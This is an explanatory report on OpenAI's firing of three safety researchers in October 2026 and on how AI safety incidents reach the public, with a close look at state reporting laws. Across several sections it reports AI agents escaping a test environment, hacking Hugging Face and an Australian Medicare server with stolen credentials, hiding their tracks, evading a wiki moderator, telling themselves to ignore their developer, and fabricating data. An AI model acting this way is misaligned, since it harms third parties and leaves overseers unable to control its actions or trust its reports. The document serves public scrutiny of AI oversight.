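# Commentary on AI companies' self-policing and whistleblowing after OpenAI's October 2026 safety firings

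## What happened at OpenAI and who commented

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its AI systems. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say they were doing their jobs and that OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Commentators soon cited the case as evidence in a larger dispute about self-policing. Under self-policing, an AI company sets, checks and enforces its own safety rules, and no outside body can compel it to do otherwise.

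When AI companies police themselves, outsiders mostly learn about danger inside a company because someone chooses to tell them. That may be the company, an employee, or an outside evaluator (an independent organisation that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices). Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's inquiry into a serious break-in by its own AI systems, and Korbak had dealt with the evaluator that OpenAI brought in to examine it. This is why three dismissals drew attention even at a large company.

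### OpenAI, METR and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's business used to be a limited liability company controlled by a nonprofit. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, and the nonprofit still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). The campaigners think the most important concession is that OpenAI's directors, when deciding on safety and security, may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. The three researchers later addressed their protest to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others.

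METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Its involvement began with the Hugging Face incident.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction) escaped from the company's test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and code, to look for information they needed for a task. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the agents broke into more than one company, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. This was the most serious of several safety incidents that summer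 (events in which an AI system does something harmful or unauthorised, or a safeguard fails).

OpenAI let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the attack. METR published a detailed report in late August, which described the investigation as "brief". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow its rival Anthropic and give outside evaluators more access. He promised embedded assessors, evaluators whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Less than three weeks later, the man who had been METR's technical contact lost his job.

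### Who the three researchers are

Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the four-page letter they published on 8 October. Korbak wrote his doctorate on methods for making language models behave as people intend, and worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in 2023. Wang led a team at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she had once been an intern. She helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

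Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for it. Since so many of her colleagues signed, support for a slowdown cannot by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed her.

Korbak and Balesni both studied monitorability, the extent to which people can follow what an AI system is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. Many current models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought reflects what the model is really doing, a person or another program can read it and catch a bad plan before the model carries it out. Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, that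 this kind of monitoring is an important part of the company's safety strategy because it lets OpenAI oversee a model's reasoning.

The three had started a joint paper on the subject before they joined the company, or in Wang's case rejoined it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique in its subtitle as a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". The co-authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and OpenAI, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, now its chief research officer. The subject became awkward for the company in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Korbak had been looking for the cause of that decline while working at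 OpenAI.

### The two accounts

OpenAI has said more about the firings since 1 October but has added few specifics. In its first statement, which Forlini (2026) reproduces in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that its work requires. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg, as cited by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, added that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which presumably means the design of its computing systems. If Bloomberg is right, OpenAI's investigation partly concerned technical material that any technology company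 would guard, whatever the motive for sharing it.

OpenAI issued a longer statement on Friday 9 October, the morning after the researchers' letter appeared. It wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), an AFP report, says the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, but OpenAI did not say what they had left out. The company told *Fortune* of a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. It also denied the central accusation, saying the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

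The researchers each posted an account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He said the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job." According to him, nobody told him which message was at fault or when he had sent it, and nobody put anything in writing.

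Balesni gives a similar account. He says someone on his exit call told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any. He called the stated grounds a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three with specific concerns, predicting that it would not.

Wang's case differs from the other two and poorly fits the early reports, which described all three as having shared information with outsiders. She says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages arrived in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. She opened a sensitive one by accident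 and, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, told the executive within minutes. Her account involves no outside group. In one of its early statements, OpenAI mentioned policies on "accessing" as well as handling sensitive information, which would cover a case like hers.

The two accounts differ less than they first appear to. Korbak agrees that he talked to METR a great deal. Balesni agrees that he gave materials to people outside the company, though he says he first removed the sensitive details, kept his managers informed, and worked in discussion with board members and senior executives. Wang agrees that she opened the email. The remaining disputes are whether any of this broke a rule, whether the three did more of it than they have admitted, and why OpenAI fired them.

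OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential material but no settled practice for what an evaluator may see during an emergency. The policy's text and date would help settle the dispute.

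OpenAI's denial does not quite address Korbak's complaint. The company says it did not fire anybody for raising concerns, while Korbak's account of the meeting is that it fired him for how he dealt with METR. Both could be true. Forlini notes that OpenAI's answer to *Fortune* did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. Yet the company told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group (NPR's paraphrase), which seems to imply that some of it involved that work. Korbak's account is one person's recollection of a conversation, and METR declined to comment on the firings. Still, OpenAI's remark to NPR makes it harder to believe that contact with an evaluator played no part in the decision.

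### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Most of it is about the people who still work there. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone fired, every employee has to guess what is allowed. They fear that others will keep quiet because of what happened to someone who spoke.

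The three also answer rumours, saying they were not the source of a 1 September article in the technology news site *The Information* about security concerns over a secret technique behind Astra, and do not know who was. They say they had no reason to leak the story because it damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits on models that people cannot monitor. They mention another allegation, about a shared memo at board level, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals.

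The letter ends with three requests. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside assessors, and should not use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. It should also preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models. The researchers want no company to go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as the industry depends on reading a model's reasoning for safety. They quote Pachocki, who had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Finally, OpenAI should keep a culture where its safety researchers can talk openly with colleagues and outside experts, and should clearly set out how employees may work with external organisations.

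By asking for clear rules, the researchers imply that the old ones were unclear, which supports their defence. But they also concede that OpenAI can set some limits on sharing. They do not claim a right to share whatever they judge important for safety.

OpenAI accepted all of the recommendations. NPR obtained a memo from the company in which an unnamed research leader said that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with them and did not dismiss employees for raising concerns. OpenAI said the memo went to staff on 7 October, a day before the letter became public, so its leaders had evidently seen the recommendations by then. In its public statement of 9 October, OpenAI added that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. It agreed that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and praised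 the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

So the parties say they support the same policy. Agreeing requires little of the company at first. Of the requests, the one for embedded assessors is the easiest to check later, by whether the contracts exist.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said what information the three shared or mishandled, and Bloomberg's brief description is the closest available account. The company has not named the outside organisation either. Korbak says he was told the reason was his communication with METR, while Balesni mentions only "third party safety organizations". OpenAI also has not identified the policy that any of them broke, or explained whether one investigation found a single episode involving all three or separate lapses that it chose to punish together. Nolan adds that it is unclear whether the information had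 anything to do with the safety incidents, a point that many of the angrier reactions overlooked.

Employers have ordinary reasons to keep quiet in public. Describing leaked information in detail leaks it again, and employers seldom discuss individual staff publicly when the staff might sue. These reasons apply much less to what a company tells the researchers themselves, yet Korbak says he has received nothing in writing either. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit appears to have followed, and the statements of 9 October still seem to be OpenAI's fullest explanation.

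### The commentary

The earliest piece, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), appeared on the progressive American news site Common Dreams the day the news broke. Its headline closely follows a phrase that Congressman Greg Casar had posted on X. Casar also promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. In ordinary speech, a whistleblower is an insider who reveals wrongdoing or danger, but in law the word covers only a person whose disclosure meets the conditions of a particular statute. Much of the later argument depends on that difference.

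Beatrice Nolan, a reporter at *Fortune*, wrote in the magazine's newsletter on 5 October that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. She was cautious about the dismissals and thought the three employees probably did not legally qualify as whistleblowers. Her colleague Emily Forlini published a news report on 9 October, which is included here because so much of it relies on her comparison of the two sides' statements. She concluded that accounts of the reasons for the firings varied and that there was "nothing concrete".

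On 12 October, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) made the broadest attack in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article for *Fortune*. They argue that under voluntary self-policing a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They base this on the order of events. Altman praised embedded assessors on 12 September, OpenAI signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September, and the firings came two days later. The three write as people who have worked inside a leading AI lab and who help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they know the subject well but are not neutral. In their summary, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so, which closely matches Korbak's account but has little in common with Wang's. The newsletter *Understanding AI* took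 up a related charge, that OpenAI has lost its credibility.

Common Dreams and Nolan both published before the researchers had given their account, as Nolan acknowledges. Neither could have known about Wang's email, Korbak's meeting with the head of safety, or the claim that internal policies were still being developed. When Casar spoke of whistleblowers on 1 October, he was relying on a newspaper report that the three had passed information to a safety group and on a short statement from OpenAI.

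## Who decides what the public learns about AI safety incidents

The standfirst of Nolan's newsletter (the summary line that goes with the headline) presents the firings as proof that AI labs "alone decide what the public learns" when something goes wrong, at least for now. Her text is much more cautious. Nolan thinks OpenAI should have disclosed some of its agents' hacks sooner, and adds that the company has conceded it needs clearer standards. But she leaves open whether the shared information concerned those hacks. If it did not, the firings are poor evidence about who controls news of an incident. She also lists regulators who had begun to demand answers from OpenAI, which casts doubt on the word "alone". Editors often write standfirsts, so the stronger claim may not be hers.

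How OpenAI's incidents became public in the summer and autumn of 2026 tests the claim better than the firings do.

### How an incident reaches the public

Somebody first has to notice that an AI agent has done something wrong, and in the worst case of the year, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November. According to its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

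In Australia, by contrast, nobody noticed when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach itself almost two months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company was then reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

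The company decides how to classify an incident, because its staff hold the logs, and the classification affects what it must report. California law requires a company that identifies a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. The term also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which investigations of such incidents feed into the company's risk assessments. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. An event that fits none of these categories triggers no reporting deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes this point about an incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German-language wiki with messages to one another, which fits neither European category cleanly. OpenAI also disputed that this activity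 was a hacking attempt, according to the technology site tbreak.

A company that finds an incident itself can also choose when to tell the victim. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. In the meantime, Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, who said that Altman did not mention the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports and OpenAI's own statements, includes the company's explanation that it wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

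OpenAI's email went to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, which staff checked once a day. They opened the message on the afternoon of 11 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after OpenAI had sent it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. By then, OpenAI and the government had both known about it for two weeks. The tabled documents also show that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

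The table sets out four incidents from 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July; the attack lasted about two and a half days | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI | Week of 20 July, when OpenAI announced it | Within a week of OpenAI's discovery on 19 July |
| German-language wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator saw spam on 2 June; outside researchers uncovered the agents' activity in late August | Start of September, through Reuters | More than 14 weeks from the first posts |
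| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September, through the Australian government | 14 weeks |
| US government websites | Dates not reported | OpenAI; separately, the research lab Transluce | 25 September | Unknown |

For the first 55 days of the 14-week delay in the Australian case, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. For the next 29 days it knew but did not tell the victim. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last two weeks. The company chose to keep quiet only during the middle period, although the first period reflects badly on its monitoring.

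The incident on DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site that anyone can edit, does OpenAI more damage. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began dumping links there on 24 May, and a human moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning ZZZ. TechSpot reports that the researchers who uncovered the activity reconstructed around 18,000 posts, in which agents shared answers and ways of evading detection.

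The activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, Willison writes. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew that its agents were writing on the open web four weeks before the company learned of the Hugging Face attack. The agents' task may instead have ended, and a last burst of edits on another topic came on 1 and 2 July. But Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing, and Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months. OpenAI denied Reuters's further claim that its lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation. California alleges in its complaint that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Thousands of edits to someone else's website look like such a sign.

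The episode involving US government websites was milder. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents took publicly available information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials and no access to accounts or non-public information there. The same day, Transluce announced that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a rudimentary, unsuccessful attempt to hack the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. OpenAI's disclosure had not covered this attempt.

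### OpenAI's voluntary process

On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for disclosing future ones (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). In one incident, an unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions into the summaries it keeps of its own work, including to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys and made up earnings data when it could not get the data it needed. Agents in supposedly separate training runs also used an internal OpenAI repository as a message board. The oldest incident dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the public heard of it.

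Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer and have no stated time limit. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, the employee can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says it leans towards transparency when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

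This is more than the company had before, and probably more than the law requires. The main weakness is the slow track, which OpenAI says will generally take complex cases involving third parties. All four incidents in the table involved third parties. The deadlines are tightest when only OpenAI's own systems are affected, and a case like the Medicare breach may have no deadline. OpenAI can publish a notice before it finishes investigating but does not have to, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. Everyone in the chain of appeal works for OpenAI.

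There is good reason to delay telling the public about a security flaw in a server, because criminals can use the information until the owner fixes the flaw. But the same risk is a reason to tell the owner quickly, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia.

Disclosures came faster after September. According to Nolan, by the start of October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to what it calls misaligned agent activity, including a second case in which its agents had targeted the Australian government. *Fortune* reported that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI told the Associated Press that an alert may concern only a design flaw or a weakness the organisation might want to fix. It also said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public web pages, but outsiders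 cannot easily check this because OpenAI chose which runs to review and decided what counted as routine.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no shared disclosure standards. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sees that lack of standards as the problem. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) argues that whether the public learns of a serious incident "should not depend on a company choosing to disclose". Just as airlines and banks have reporting duties, he wants AI companies to be required to file reports that cover internal training and testing, and also to preserve the logs. If a company can delete the record of a training run, later investigators will have little to examine.

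### Other routes to the public

The clearest case in which an AI company does not decide alone what the public learns is an incident with an outside victim. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did and could have announced it without OpenAI's agreement. Outsiders could also check OpenAI's account against Hugging Face's. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at length some critics' suspicion in July that OpenAI was exaggerating to impress investors, but also notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, seemed to back OpenAI's account. A company that controls its own disclosures might overstate an incident as well as hide one, and a victim with its own logs makes both harder.

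Independent researchers have uncovered further incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, the group that exposed the wiki, had within days identified several more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, joined the search by giving the published data to his own AI agent. He told it to look for signs of the swarm, such as the odd names the agents gave themselves and phrases they reused. He belongs to a Discord group called Swarmchasers, which says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

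These searches can find only what agents leave on the open web, and they seldom prove whose agents left it. Transluce said some of the activity it found, on sites belonging to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and several states, was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". The researchers did not find the wiki activity until late August, almost two months after the agents had left.

Governments can also investigate incidents themselves. The AI Security Institute, the British body where Wang once worked, reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity challenge. Most of the behaviour came from an agent powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American. The institute published the report itself but declined to give interviews about it.

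Outside evaluators are a weaker exception, because the company grants them access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. Their report was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own was 37. The preface to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. That is reassuring about the week they studied, but they had no comparable view of May and June, when agents were active on the wiki and in the Medicare portal.

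For the most part, politicians have only been able to ask questions. Fortune (2026) reported that after the wiki story broke, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union.

Subpoenas are stronger, since refusing one has legal consequences. The California Attorney General's Office announced on 30 September that it had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that already covered the Hugging Face incident (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more detail on the security and risks of OpenAI's models. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was pursuing its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. In mid-October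 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the documents it wanted included some on safety incidents.

Investigators who subpoena a company need not publish what they receive, and the company can delay its response, as California says OpenAI did. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state, in its lawsuit of 16 November, accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state describes OpenAI's answers to the attorney general's subpoenas as a smattering of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the state's allegations are true, even an official with legal powers had, by mid-November, received little more than OpenAI had already chosen to tell others. But the lawsuit put new pressure on the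 company and made the state's version of events public, neither of which was OpenAI's choice.

### What California and New York require

Two state laws require developers to report incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Members of the public may also file reports, so the researchers who found the wiki could have sent one.

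New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bores introduced the Assembly's version of the amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word but gives companies 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, which prevents a company from extending the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the reports go to a new office in the state's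 Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other government bodies, including the attorney general.

Both laws require companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new model, and both forbid materially false or misleading statements about that risk. But both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislators gave as their reason in the bill that publishing such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Each state will instead produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Legislature as its recipient. New York's first is due a year later. CalMatters (2025) noted when SB 53 was new that the law's transparency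 measures stop short of full public visibility, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

### The Australian breach under both laws

Suppose that both laws had applied when OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and that the model involved had been trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a "frontier model" under both laws. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records,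 personal information or credentials.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident.

- **Somebody gets at a model's weights and a person is hurt or killed.** The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. The Australian breach concerned somebody else's server, so this does not apply.
- **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The list of ways this could happen includes a cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight, which describes the agent's conduct rather well. The scale is nowhere near. A lawyer might argue that a small harm counts if it comes from a large risk, but the more natural reading is that a risk of mass harm has not materialised until mass harm occurs.
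- **The developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed.** OpenAI arguably lost control. Nobody was hurt.
- **A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the only kind that needs no injury or damage. The deception must be aimed at the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it. In the published accounts the agent broke into a government server, and nothing in them suggests that it tricked OpenAI.

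So on the known facts, neither law would have required a report. An AI agent's hack of a foreign government's computer need not count as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt and the agent does not deceive the company that built it.

If OpenAI had found in the logs that the agent was hiding its actions from the company in a sufficiently alarming way, it would have had to report the incident to California. Taking 12 August as the date of discovery, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. New York's deadline would have been about 15 August if its law had been in force. That law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it might not apply to an unreleased model running elsewhere. Neither deadline would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. Officials in California and New York could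 have passed the reports to other authorities but had no duty to tell Australia, and the reporting rules in both laws don't require the company to tell the victim. At most, an Australian reader would have found an unnamed incident counted in a state's annual summary.

The Hugging Face attack fits much better. Carson writes that the agents tried to erase traces of their behaviour so that OpenAI's engineers would not find out, which sounds like the fourth kind of incident. Counting from 19 July, a report would have been due by 3 August. The reports are exempt from disclosure, so the public cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

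### How much of the claim survives

Nolan's standfirst is wrong about incidents that damage somebody else's systems, because the victim may notice and researchers may find traces. In those cases the company gets a head start, which lasted 29 days in Australia and perhaps ten weeks with the wiki. The standfirst is right about misbehaviour that stays inside a company's own computers. No outsider searching the web would have found the instructions that OpenAI's unreleased model wrote into its own summaries. Unless such a case meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, neither state's law requires the company to report it, and even a reported case reaches the public only as part of an anonymous total.

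This could change without a new statute, at least in New York, where the new office has the power to consider further reporting or publication requirements. Until an authority uses such a power, the public will hear about an internal incident if the company chooses to publish it, if an investigator knows enough to ask and publishes the answer, or if an employee tells someone.

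## The claim that OpenAI fired whistleblowers

Casar believed OpenAI had punished three employees for sharing information with an outsider. On 1 October he wrote on X that "this looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and asked what the company was hiding. The standfirst of the Common Dreams article quotes an unnamed campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls to slow AI development with the dismissals, saying he was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe".

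Rep. Greg Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, according to another Common Dreams article. He was already in a dispute with OpenAI about disclosure. On 10 August, he had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. According to his 2 September press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies sent some information but neither met the standard he had asked for.

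He followed up on the firings with a letter to Altman, dated 29 October and sent by twenty House Democrats. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that it contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. These are sensible questions, but in the same letter the lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" before they had the answers.

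The campaigner's contrast has a similar weakness, because a company can sincerely want AI development to slow down and still fire someone for leaking its designs. Altman looks insincere only if OpenAI fired the three for their safety work.

OpenAI fired whistleblowers, in the ordinary sense of the word, if the three revealed information about danger or wrongdoing and OpenAI fired them for revealing it.

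### What the researchers revealed

Most of the evidence that the three researchers revealed anything comes from OpenAI. Casar accepted the company's allegation that they had passed information to outsiders and objected to how it had responded. But according to Constantin, the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. If this is true, they were employees wrongly accused of a leak, not whistleblowers, when OpenAI fired them.

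The letter by Korbak and colleagues does not contain the word "whistleblower". The three write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Korbak was OpenAI's contact for METR. Balesni ran work on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. The letter says this work can succeed only through extensive communication with people outside OpenAI. It is hard to see how OpenAI could agree on such commitments with its competitors if the employee responsible could not discuss them.

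A whistleblower usually goes around a company's approved channels because those channels have failed. Korbak and Balesni say they were working inside them. For outside oversight, this is in one way the more serious accusation. If OpenAI fires people for contacts their managers knew about, anyone with a similar job is at risk, not only those who leak in secret.

Reports later in October gave more detail about the alleged leak. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly fired the three after inspecting their personal phones and learning that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically. Signal is an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

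Greenblatt co-wrote the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face incident, so Korbak and Balesni, who worked on OpenAI's side of that inquiry, had good reason to be in touch with him. That does not explain why they would use disappearing messages, which an employer looking for a leak could reasonably find suspicious. But plenty of people who care about privacy use that setting for all their messages. Once the messages are deleted, neither OpenAI nor the three can use them to show whether the three leaked anything.

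The Signal story fits poorly with what Wang says OpenAI told her, which was about an executive's email. Both could be among the grounds for the firings, since OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once.

### Trade secrets and warnings

If the three did pass something on, it doesn't sound much like a report of wrongdoing. Bloomberg's early report mentioned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the later reports mention model designs.

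In AI, though, a design can be both a trade secret and a danger. A technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out may be valuable to competitors, but it also makes the model harder to monitor. The article in *The Information* that the three deny leaking was about supposed new architectures of this kind. An employee who described one to a safety researcher would have leaked intellectual property, but would also be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense. Disclosing details of the company's computing systems is less likely to count as whistleblowing, although even these might concern safety after OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment over the summer.

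Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes that he had no firm opinion because he did not know what information the employees had shared or with whom. He doubted that any law protected them, but added that this did not settle whether OpenAI had acted rightly. The reports about Greenblatt suggest who received the information but add little about what it was.

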